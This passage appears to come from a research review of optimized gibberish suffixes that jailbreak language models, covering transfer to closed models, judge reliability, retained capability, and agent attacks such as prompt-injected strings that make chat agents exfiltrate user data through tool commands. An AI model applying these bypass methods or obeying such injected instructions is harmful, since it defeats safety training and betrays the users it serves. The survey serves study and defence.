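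Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, connected this idea to refusals by testing suffixes that carry an ordinary style of response, such as verse. The verse suffix changed the style of Llama-2-7B's replies to 88% of harmless requests, but the model still answered none of 520 harmful requests. A suffix for another everyday format changed the replies to 87% of harmless requests, and the model answered 67.8% of the harmful ones. On Mistral-7B, which had weaker safety training, both suffixes overcame most refusals. A suffix with a harmless meaning can therefore undo safety training, but such a meaning is not enough on its own.

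The difference may be how strongly each suffix influences the model. Zhao and colleagues compared the final activation for a request with a suffix to the activations for the request and the suffix alone. With the verse style, the combined activation was almost the same as the request's (a correlation of 0.95). With the other style, it was closer to the suffix's (0.78). This agrees with Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding about suffixes that dominate the template tokens, although Zhao and colleagues used suffixes made of arbitrary vectors for these measurements, which no user could type.

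They also looked for styles in suffixes optimized to get harmful answers. When they added these suffixes to harmless requests, some gave the replies a recognizable style, such as repeating phrases or turning the reply into a basic programming exercise. They found no style in the others, and concede that those may carry no feature or one they failed to recognize. The claim that a suffix works through a feature is hard to refute if an unrecognized feature is always possible, so these remaining suffixes may still work by accident.

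### Whether a meaning would rescue the intuition

If the suffixes do carry features, a defender of the intuition can argue that they were never nonsense. The intuition is about meaningless input, so a string that means something to the model is not a counterexample, even if it looks strange to us.

This is a fair reply to some of the evidence. A string that models can turn back into an arithmetic problem still contains that problem, and a suffix that asks for a sentence starting with "Sure" is a clumsy instruction. If all working suffixes were like these, they would be ordinary jailbreaks written in garbled text, and the no-exceptions claim could still hold for text that really has no content.

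The reply needs a test of meaning that does not depend on the result, however. If we call a string meaningful because it got a harmful answer, the claim is true by definition and cannot help us predict what a model will do. The independent tests give conflicting results. The prompts in *Talking Nonsense* have perplexity as high as that of random tokens, so by this measure they are nonsense to the model as well as to us. The strings found by Duan and colleagues are meaningful by the test of whether the model can translate them, but the search selected them for that property. GCG selects a suffix only for making the target response likely, so the model need not be able to translate it.

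People who expect gibberish to be harmless use "meaning" in a different sense, for something that a message communicates, such as a request or a story that misleads the model. A leftover scrap of encyclopedia formatting communicates nothing of this kind, but it still carries information, as smoke does about fire. If the feature reading is right, these people are correct that input with no information is unlikely to do anything in particular, but a string can express less than they assume and still change what the model does.

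A readable message also does not fully explain the strength of a suffix that contains one. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested clear demands for agreement, and these had much less influence than GCG suffixes. The rest of the effect must come from features that people do not recognize or from quirks of the particular model. If quirks are responsible, the suffix should be much weaker on a model with different weights.

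## Which other requests and models a suffix works on

Trying a suffix on models that weren't used to find it tests the idea that suffixes work by accident. It also matters in practice because nobody outside OpenAI can compute gradients for GPT-4, so an attacker has to find a suffix on an open model and hope that it also works on GPT-4.

A suffix's universality is the share of a large set of requests that a given model answers when the suffix is added. Transfer is whether the suffix works on a model that wasn't used in the search for it. A suffix can have either property without the other. It might get Vicuna to answer every request but have no effect on Llama 2, or it might work on ten models but only for one request. Many experiments change the request and the model together, so it is unclear which change caused a low score.

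### Closed chatbots in 2023

Zou and colleagues ran the best-known transfer test. They made two suffixes by searching on both Vicuna models together, and a third by searching on those models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then sent 388 new requests to five closed models, trying each request with each suffix and with all three joined into one string. The last row of the table counts a request as answered if any of these four strings worked.

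| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
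| Any of the four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The suffixes clearly carried over to four of the five models and worked far better than a plain instruction to begin by agreeing. Joining the suffixes into one long string made the attack much more successful on GPT-3.5 but less successful on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the string and replied with a request for clarification.

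The PaLM-2 figures are not comparable with the others. The GPT and Claude models ran with randomness turned off and gave one reply to each message. For PaLM-2, Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies and counted a success if any of them was harmful, so the 66.0% figure is based on up to 32 replies per request.

Zou and colleagues told the companies about the results before publishing and expected the examples to stop working. The table therefore describes these models as they were in mid-2023.

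### Why GPT-3.5 was the easiest target

Newer models resisted better, but Zou and colleagues warned that this may not mean safety training was improving, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on replies from ChatGPT. Training one model on another's output, known as distillation, tends to make the two respond alike. Researchers studying images had already found that attacks transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. GPT-3.5 may have been vulnerable because the search used Vicuna, which was in effect a rough copy of it.

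They proposed testing this by distilling Claude and GPT-4 in the same way. They did report that suffixes optimized on LLaMA models finetuned on Claude's output had a higher average success rate on closed models than other suffixes. But that average covers several closed models, so it doesn't show whether the advantage came from Claude. The distillation account also doesn't explain why adding Guanaco to the search raised success on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%. Each figure comes from only one or two searches, so some of that jump could be luck.

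Longer searches did not always help. In the run on four models, the loss fell steeply for the first half of the 500 rounds and then levelled off. Success on closed models rose during the first half, then fell. Zou and colleagues read the fall as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the search had begun to exploit details specific to the source models. If so, a single suffix can exploit both features that many models share and quirks that only one has, and the balance between them shifts as the search continues.

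### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, asked how regularly the method produces suffixes that transfer. They took three groups of source models that Zou and colleagues had used, ran the search three times on each group, and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They scored each suffix by its gain:

gain = max(0, success rate with the suffix − success rate without it).

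If a model answers 30% of harmful requests without the suffix and 35% with it, the gain is 5 points, whereas the plain success rate would make the suffix look much more effective. Meade and colleagues also replaced the list of refusal phrases with a stricter judge, Llama Guard, a model that detects harmful content. They tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests used in the search, so these suffixes did not need to be universal to succeed.

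The mean gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, but some suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. Suffixes optimized directly on the resistant models also failed to transfer consistently, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Many barely worked even on the model they were optimized on. For example, suffixes optimized on Llama2-13B-Chat had an average gain of only 4 points on that model.

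Meade and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers trained the models. In supervised finetuning, a model learns to reproduce example replies, including refusals. In preference optimization, it learns from comparisons between replies, which make the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. The models that suffixes rarely affected, Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling, had all gone through preference optimization for safety.

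Comparing models from different companies can't isolate the effect of training, so Meade and colleagues compared two models built from the same base. They finetuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on replies written by Llama2-7B-Chat. Without a suffix, the finetuned model gave harmful replies to 0.2% of requests, averaged over five test sets, compared with 0.0% for Llama2-7B-Chat. It had learned to refuse harmful requests, but a suffix search broke it within the first few rounds, while Llama2-7B-Chat was much slower and harder to break.

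This experiment also bears on the distillation explanation, although Meade and colleagues do not present it that way. Llama2-7B-Chat almost completely resisted suffixes from all 21 sources they tried, including the imitation, which is a distilled copy of it. Distillation may have made GPT-3.5 an easier target, but suffixes from a distilled copy are evidently not enough to break a model with strong defences.

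Preference optimization does not explain every failure. Suffixes also often failed to transfer to OpenChat-3.5-7B, which had no such safety training. Some searches had also not converged when they reached the 24-hour limit. Two of the three suffixes optimized jointly on both Llama 2 models got no harmful replies from either.

Meade and colleagues say that none of this contradicts the earlier results. They reproduced some of those results, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. Some suffixes do transfer to some models, as Zou and colleagues showed. Meade and colleagues dispute the broader belief that the search regularly finds suffixes that work on models in general. They say that suffixes for the resistant models may exist.

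Suffixes carried over to new requests much better than to new models. On models with supervised finetuning alone, suffixes found with 25 requests also worked on new ones, including requests for hate speech and for one-sided arguments on controversial topics, neither of which the search had used. Such suffixes can work on nearly all requests to one model and still be useless on another.

### The best suffix out of fifty

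In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that getting a universal suffix often doesn't require searching over many requests at once. They ran GCG separately for each of 50 AdvBench requests, using one model at a time, and then tried every suffix on all 50 requests.

On Llama-2, a suffix got its own request answered 34% of the time, while the best of the 50 suffixes got 88% of all the requests answered. On Llama-3, the two figures were 2% and 18%. Transfer to other models improved in the same way, with success rates rising from 22% to 82% for one version of Mistral, from 54% to 92% for another, and from 50% to 94% for Vicuna. Transfer to Llama-2 and Llama-3 remained low, in line with what Meade and colleagues had found.

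Choosing the best of 50 was bound to help, but the average suffix also did better across all the requests than on the one it was made for. This should not happen if the search works well, because the ideal suffix for a request would work at least as well on it as any other suffix. Huang and colleagues therefore conclude that GCG usually stops far from the best solution. They also suspect that how likely a suffix makes a particular opening is a poor predictor of whether the model will answer that request. When they reran GCG from ten different random starts, the suffixes varied widely in universality. Some requests also yielded significantly better suffixes than others.

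Fewer than 10% of the suffixes were broadly usable, which helps reconcile these results with those of Meade and colleagues. If 8% of searches produce a good suffix, three searches have only a 22% chance of producing at least one, while 50 searches have a 98% chance. So an average over three runs will usually show little transfer, even though an attacker who ran many searches would find some.

The best suffixes had an advantage in this experiment, because Huang and colleagues chose and scored them on the same 50 requests, separately for each target model. They corrected this in a later test with 50 new requests, where the best GCG suffix from Llama-3 worked on 20% of requests to GPT-3.5, 2% to GPT-4o and none to GPT-4. Trying all 50 suffixes raised the figure for GPT-3.5 to 70% but left GPT-4o at 2%. An earlier version of the work, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*,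 reported 50% on GPT-3.5 for the best suffix from Llama-2, so the source model may matter a lot.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the broadly usable suffixes switch off refusal in general, instead of only making the model start its answer a certain way. To test this, they made the search also reduce activity along the refusal direction. The best gibberish suffix from this search worked on 86% of requests to GPT-3.5, 30% to GPT-4 and 22% to GPT-4o. The new search also used a different target response, but that made only a small difference in their tests on Llama-3.

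### What predicts success

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) examined the role of the refusal direction on a much larger scale in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests on Qwen-2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests to the same model, for a total of 990,000 combinations of request and suffix per model.

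They computed three quantities for each combination. Let v be the refusal direction, aᵢ the activation at the end of request i, and aᵢⱼ the activation when suffix j follows that request.

- Refusal connectivity measures how strongly the bare request activates refusal: aᵢ · v.
- Suffix push measures how far the suffix reduces that activation: aᵢ · v − aᵢⱼ · v.
- Orthogonal shift measures how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions: ‖(aᵢⱼ − P(aᵢⱼ)) − (aᵢ − P(aᵢ))‖, where P(a) = (a · v / ‖v‖²) v is the part of a that lies along v.

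Suppose each activation had only two numbers and v were (1, 0). If a suffix moved a request's activation from (5, 2) to (1, 5), the refusal connectivity would be 5, the push 4 and the orthogonal shift 3.

Ball and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each quantity changes the odds of success when the others stay the same. The table gives the change in the log odds when a quantity rises by one standard deviation.

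| Quantity | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Suffix push is the most dependable predictor of success. An increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 21 on Qwen (e^3.05) and about 3 on Llama 3.2. On Vicuna, how strongly the request alone triggers refusal matters more than suffix push.

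The orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. On its own, it was associated with higher success on all four models, but in the joint regression its coefficient became negative for Vicuna and Llama 2. Suffixes that move an activation a long way probably also tend to push it away from refusal, and that push explains most of their success. The three quantities and their interactions accounted for 69% of the variation in success on Qwen but only 19% on Llama 3.2, which was harder to break.

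Similarity between requests, by contrast, hardly mattered. Ball and colleagues compared the meaning of the request used to find a suffix with that of the request they tried it on, and the similarity explained at most 5% of the variation. A suffix found for one kind of crime is therefore not much more likely to work on a similar crime than on something unrelated. We would expect this if the suffix acts mainly on refusal and carries little information about the subject.

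These are correlations, and attempts to use them had small effects. When Ball and colleagues changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favour a larger push, the share of successful combinations rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting. Giving the push too much weight lowered the share below 1.4%. Rewording requests to trigger refusal less also made suffixes somewhat more successful, but the correlation was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

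### Transfer in one direction

Ball and colleagues also swapped suffixes between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which they describe as the more aligned of the two, worked fairly often on Qwen, and a larger push again predicted success. Suffixes from Qwen almost never worked on Llama 3.2, so there were too few successes to identify any pattern.

When a suffix optimized on a model with strong safety training also works on a weaker model, the suffix may be stronger than it needs to be, or the weaker model may give in to almost any suffix, whichever model it was optimized on. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) provide a way to compare these explanations in *Beyond Suffixes*. They optimized suffixes on each of five open models and tested them on all five, using 100 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as the judge.

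| Suffix found on | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 11% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 45% | 34% | 0% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 19% |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% | 4% | 44% | 40% | 24% |
| Vicuna-7B | 10% | 1% | 34% | 0% | 91% |

No suffix made for another model worked on Llama 2. Among suffixes tested on models they weren't made for, those from Llama 2 had the highest success rate on every other model, or came within a percentage point of it. Success rates varied more with the model attacked than with the model the suffix came from. Suffixes from Qwen and Llama 2 worked better on DeepSeek than its own did, another sign that the search often misses better solutions.

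Eddoubi and colleagues did not report how often the models answered the same requests with no suffix, so some of the successes on Mistral and Vicuna may not be due to the suffix. The success rate of the Llama 2 string on Vicuna rose from 24% to 73% when they also counted successes with the string placed before the request. Without a random string as a control, we can't tell whether the optimized tokens mattered in that position or whether any random text would have had the same effect.

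Transfer also depends on how similar the models are. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. For each pair, the researchers fed both models 10,000 ordinary prompts and measured how closely the models matched in which prompts produced the most similar activations. The closer the match, the better a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other, and no closely matched pair showed low transfer. The study tested jailbreaks in general rather than GCG suffixes, but the result fits the feature reading, on which a suffix transfers by exploiting something that both models have learned.

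### Newer models and reasoning models

Several papers have since tried GCG suffixes from open models on closed ones. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) and *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) both compared them with other attacks. The table combines their results with those of Huang and colleagues for ordinary GCG.

| Closed model | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98.3% | *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* |
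| GPT-4o | 12.7% | *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* |
| GPT-4o | 2%, trying 50 suffixes | Huang and colleagues |
| o3-mini | 0%, trying 50 suffixes | Huang and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.3% | *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.3% | *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* |

Suffixes still worked very often on GPT-3.5, but their success rates on later models were mostly low. GPT-4.1 answered 31.3% of requests with a suffix and 16.3% with nothing added, so the suffix added only 15 percentage points. The studies used different requests and judges, so small differences between rows are not very informative.

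Gibberish suffixes scored zero against GPT-5, and so did several established attacks that use readable text in the same test. The paper's own method, which also produces readable text, reached 18.7%, so GPT-5 could still be made to answer some harmful requests.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested the newest models with published results, but on a different task. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, they studied AI agents that read emails, calendars and other outside text while working for a user. They hid a malicious instruction in that text, such as an order to send an email, and used GCG to find 15 tokens of gibberish to put on each side of it. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the instruction. They optimized the gibberish on Qwen3-4B, picked tasks on which it had worked, and tried the same strings on seven other models.

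Strings optimized on several tasks at once succeeded 47.5% of the time on the source model, 36.0% on Qwen3-32B and 29.6% on Qwen3-235B. They succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack thus transferred within one family to models almost 60 times the size of the source, but mostly failed on other families. Meade and colleagues had found no such transfer within the Llama 2 family, but their suffixes had to overcome a refusal. The gibberish doesn't account for every success, because an agent may obey a malicious instruction without it. On the source model, the instruction alone worked about a quarter of the time in one of the four test settings and almost never in two others.

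Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they reply, which gives them a chance to detect that a request is harmful. Where researchers can isolate the effect of reasoning, it seems to make suffixes only modestly less effective. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B followed the injected instruction 22.3% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the ordinary version. Tan and colleagues ran the search directly on GPT-OSS-20B, which is also a reasoning model. They suggest that it was more vulnerable to requests for harmful code because its reasoning often consists of checking whether a reply would do harm, and harmful intent is harder to spot in code.

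Reasoning does not protect a model from every kind of jailbreak. Huang and colleagues got o3-mini to answer 66% of harmful requests and DeepSeek's reasoning model to answer 90%, but with prompts that a program had developed from handwritten text, not with gibberish.

There appear to be no published tests of optimized nonsense suffixes on the leading closed models of late 2026, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The low success rates on their predecessors make easy transfer from small open models unlikely. But those rates don't rule out working suffixes for the newer models, because transfer tests only try suffixes found on other models.

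### What "reliably" can mean

Much of the disagreement about transfer comes from the word "reliably", which can describe the search, a suffix or a single message. Meade and colleagues call the search reliable if most runs produce a good suffix, and they call transfer consistent if a suffix from a given source works on most other models. GCG meets neither standard in their experiments.

An attacker needs only one good suffix, however many searches failed, as long as they can tell which one it is. Picking the best of 50 suffixes by trying each on 50 requests takes 2,500 messages to the target model, and after that each new request takes only one. Someone who copies a suffix without testing it can expect only the average success rate, which is low for most pairs of models.

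The 47.4% success rate on GPT-3.5 is the share of requests it answered, not the chance that any given message would work. With randomness turned off, the model either always answered a given message or always refused it, so resending a refused message would not have helped, but rewording it often did. One of Zou's team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that GPT-3.5 had refused despite the suffixes, for example by asking for a tutorial instead of instructions, and the model then answered nearly all of them.

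## How capable the harmful answers and actions are

The incompetence claim is that unfamiliar input leads only to incompetent failure. Only correct, usable answers to harmful requests count against it. A success rate measures how often a model answers such requests, but few of the judges behind the success rates above check whether the answers are correct.

### How the judge changes the result

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared six methods of judging whether attacks succeeded with the majority verdict of three experts, who agreed 95% of the time. Zou and colleagues' refusal-phrase rule matched the majority verdict about 80% of the time, as did Llama Guard, the classifier that Meade and colleagues used. The refusal-phrase rule counted 23% of the failed attempts as successes. If that rate held elsewhere, an attack that never worked would appear to succeed almost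 a quarter of the time. A classifier based on the older language model BERT missed 74% of the real successes.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 replies that people had already labelled. It reports each judge's precision, the share of the replies it flags that are really harmful, and its recall, the share of the harmful replies that it flags. Together, these determine how far a reported success rate is from the real one:

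reported rate = real rate × recall / precision.

A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. If half of a model's replies were harmful, a judge with that precision and recall would label 58% of them harmful. Three chat models that graded the same replies had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. Judges like these could label anywhere from about 3% to 40% of the same model's replies harmful.

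Chat models used as judges are also easy to fool. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful reply reversed their verdicts 57% to 100% of the time, and much of this effect came from a single sentence of refusal at the start. The trained classifier changed its verdict at most 6.7% of the time under such framing. But a GCG attack using the classifier's own weights reversed 21 of 30 confident, correct verdicts.

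Other errors make attacks look more dangerous than they are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reviews evidence that judges react more to malicious-sounding language than to real harmful knowledge, and that some models give deceptive answers that only sound harmful. It concludes that newer attacks may exploit the judge better than older ones without succeeding more often. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) found that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. Its experiments used small models, with judges of 8 to 12 billion parameters, so larger judges may be more consistent.

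### Grading quality as well as willingness

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a finding that GPT-4 would answer 43% of harmful requests translated into Scots Gaelic. The published example appeared to show the start of instructions for making a bomb, but the complete replies they read were generally vacuous or incoherent and contained nothing usable about explosives.

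They responded with StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests and a judge that grades the quality of each answer. They chose requests whose answers someone could check, and excluded ones that a moderately capable model could not answer. The judge is a language model that decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, it computes

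score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Take again the model that refuses to write limericks. If a suffix makes it write five lines about a teapot that don't rhyme, a judge might give 4 for specificity and 2 for how convincing it is. These become 0.75 and 0.25, so the score is 0.5. The refusal-phrase rule would count the same reply as a complete success.

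To find out which judges agree with people, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate replies from four models. They included Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so that the sample would contain really harmful answers. They then compared the median human rating for each of 1,361 replies with the judges' scores. In the table below, bias is the average amount by which a judge's score exceeds the human one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of 17 attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking.

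| Judge | Bias | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | 0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

The refusal-phrase rule overstated the attacks' success by almost half the scale. It also tended to rank the attacks in reverse order, although a correlation of −0.394 among 17 attacks could be due to chance. The HarmBench classifier did almost as well as StrongREJECT, so the GCG results that Arditi and colleagues scored with the HarmBench classifier are more credible than most.

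A high StrongREJECT score doesn't establish that an answer is true. Under the grading instructions, reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge rates how convincing the answer is and chooses the higher rating when unsure. A fluent answer could therefore score high even if it contains a mistake that makes it useless.

Souly and colleagues then tried 37 attacks on three models. Two versions of GCG were effective against GPT-3.5 Turbo but not against GPT-4o or Llama-3.1 70B. The researchers suggest this may be because developers had trained the newer models to resist such suffixes. The GPT-3.5 result is evidence against the incompetence claim, because incoherent answers would have scored close to zero.

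### Whether attacks make a model less able

Most of the 37 attacks scored much lower than the papers that introduced them had reported. Souly and colleagues suspected that attacks often make a model less capable as well as less likely to refuse. To test this, they applied the attacks to harmful requests for Dolphin, which does not refuse, and to 171 harmless exam questions for GPT-4o, which has no reason to refuse them. They chose these tests because when an ordinary chat model scores poorly on harmful requests, the cause could be either reluctance or lack of ability. In both tests, the attacks that were best at preventing refusals in ordinary models tended to lower the quality of the answers.

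This pattern may come partly from the measurement, which used refusal phrases to decide how well an attack prevented refusals. An attack that made a model babble would therefore appear very good at preventing refusals and very bad for ability, creating the same pattern. The result also pools 37 attacks, many of which rewrite the request or put it into an unusual code, so it can't isolate the effect of a suffix.

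Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss in accuracy on questions with known answers, because few people can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. They made models refuse harmless questions on a chosen topic, used attacks to overcome the refusals, and marked the answers. The questions came from school mathematics, competition mathematics and a multiple-choice test of biology relevant to biosecurity.

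They made the model refuse by instructing it to in the system prompt, by finetuning it on examples of refusals, or by rewording maths problems to involve things like bombs instead of apples, which triggered its existing safety training. To check that the odd wording didn't make the problems harder, they also wrote versions about harmless things like unicorns and kept only the problems whose unicorn version the model solved.

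If JailUtil is the share of correct answers among the questions that the model answers under attack, and BaseUtil is the original model's accuracy, the jailbreak tax is

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil)/BaseUtil.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. If an attack got it to answer half of them and it solved 47% of those, the tax would be about 50%. Refusals don't count towards the tax, so a weak attack can have a lower tax than a strong one. The two accuracies may also cover different questions, so the tax would come out too low if an attack mostly got easy questions answered.

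PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target complies, reduced accuracy on the school maths problems the most, by as much as 92%. On the hardest competition problems, models lost more than 80% of their original accuracy under PAIR, and more than 40% under both TAP, a similar method, and translation into other languages. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, including finetuning the refusals away and filling the prompt with many examples of compliance. These attacks show that refusal training had not destroyed the ability to solve the problems.

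GCG succeeded about as often as TAP on the school maths problems, but Nikolić and colleagues describe the two methods' taxes as vastly different. TAP reduced accuracy even more on these problems than on the hardest competition ones, so GCG evidently preserved much more of the model's ability. This experiment is the closest thing to a direct test of the incompetence claim, because each suffix had to overcome a refusal and the answers had to be right. However, the refusals were artificial and the questions were harmless. To save computation, Nikolić and colleagues ran GCG only on the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, so their tests on the 405B version and Claude 3.5 Haiku don't include it.

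### Newer and more capable models

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models did not lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found instead that more capable models lost less. They applied 28 attacks to five Claude models on five sets of biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length.

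The choice of attacks probably explains much of the disagreement. Of the 28 attacks, 19 use a cipher that the model has to decode before answering. In a review of transcripts from three of the models, decoding success correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could decode some ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. More capable models are better at decoding, so they lose less performance under these attacks.

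GCG suffixes left the models nothing to decode, and the loss of accuracy was near zero for every model, even the weakest. Zhu and colleagues also found that accuracy tended to fall more when an attack added more tokens (a rank correlation of 0.69), but the loss had no significant relationship with the perplexity of the prompt. A suffix adds few tokens and has high perplexity, so this evidence suggests that it should reduce accuracy only slightly.

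The near-zero figure shows that gibberish at the end of a question doesn't confuse the tested models, but not that their abilities survive a suffix that works. Zhu and colleagues took their suffixes from an existing collection and added them to harmless questions, without considering whether they would have overcome a refusal. GCG suffixes from open models have rarely worked on recent Claude models, so Claude may have ignored these. A suffix that has no effect on refusal probably won't affect biology answers either.

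A related attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, has the same problem. The string it puts in front of the request is machine-optimized to get past a separate safety classifier, not to change what the model does. Opus 4.6 lost just 2% of its accuracy under this attack when it could reason at length. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the model ignores the string and answers the question.

Their results do undermine the idea that attacks using ciphers or elaborate scenarios degrade a model's answers enough to provide a margin of safety. They recommend that developers not rely on this degradation when arguing that a model is safe to release.

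### Why ability can survive the loss of refusal

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two explanations for jailbreaks, and under both a model can stop refusing while remaining capable. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. For example, the attacker can tell the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic agreement. The model does so because the instruction looks harmless and training penalizes refusing harmless instructions. A refusal would then have to come after an agreement, which is unusual in ordinary text. The attacker can also tell the model not to use the usual words of refusal. Both attacks exploit the model's skill at following instructions, so they don't require it to become less capable.

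The second explanation is mismatched generalization. A model learns its abilities from a huge range of text, but safety training uses far fewer and less varied examples. The model can therefore handle some inputs that it hasn't learned to refuse. For example, Wei and colleagues used requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, which some models can read but rarely encounter in safety training.

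*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for particular failures remain poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalization from attacks that combine several techniques. The idea was that a model might resist each technique alone but fail when the combination took the input outside the range of its safety training. But combining techniques might simply increase the pressure on the model to comply, so this kind of test does not clearly distinguish between the two explanations.

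An optimized suffix seems to involve both, since it makes the model begin by agreeing, as the enthusiastic instruction does, and is unlike anything in ordinary safety training. Wei and colleagues' own examples contain either a clear instruction or a code that the model can decode, but many suffixes have no recognizable instruction. This suggests that an attacker can trigger the same failure without giving the model a competing order in words.

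The request also stays in plain language before the suffix, and its activations don't change, so a model that answers it can use the same question and knowledge as it would without the suffix. Refusal and ability are at least partly separable inside the model, since Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction with little damage to other abilities.

None of this measures how good the answers to truly dangerous requests are. Checking those answers takes expert knowledge, and measuring any loss of quality requires a version of the same model that doesn't refuse. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to such versions, and suggest starting with fields like cybersecurity, where researchers can test whether an answer works.

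### Agents that misuse their tools

Some chatbots can also act, by opening web pages, sending emails or running code. The program around the model scans the model's output for commands in a fixed format and carries them out. In *Imprompter*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) used optimized text to make these chatbots leak information about their users.

In this attack, the user is the victim. An attacker posts a string online and claims, for example, that it helps improve cover letters. When a user pastes it into a conversation with a chat agent, the agent's reply contains a command that sends details from the conversation to the attacker's server. The user sees an empty reply.

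Forcing a model to issue a tool command is harder than forcing it to agree, because the command has to be correct to the last character and its content has to change with the conversation. Fu and colleagues extended GCG-style search to find strings that make a model pick out keywords from the conversation and send them in a valid command. They optimized each string on a set of conversations and tested it three times on each of 100 others.

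The table compares a plain instruction with an optimized string. The first two result columns show how often the agent produced a valid command. The last two show how many of the words it sent were in the conversation, counting only valid commands.

| Model and tool | Valid, plain | Valid, optimized | Words correct, plain | Words correct, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, image display | 86% | 90% | 86% | 87% |
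| GLM-4, browser (first format) | 32% | 92% | 6% | 86% |
| GLM-4, browser (second format) | 64% | 87% | 48% | 83% |
| GLM-4, image display | 0% | 90% | none | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, browser | 72% | 82% | 92% | 89% |

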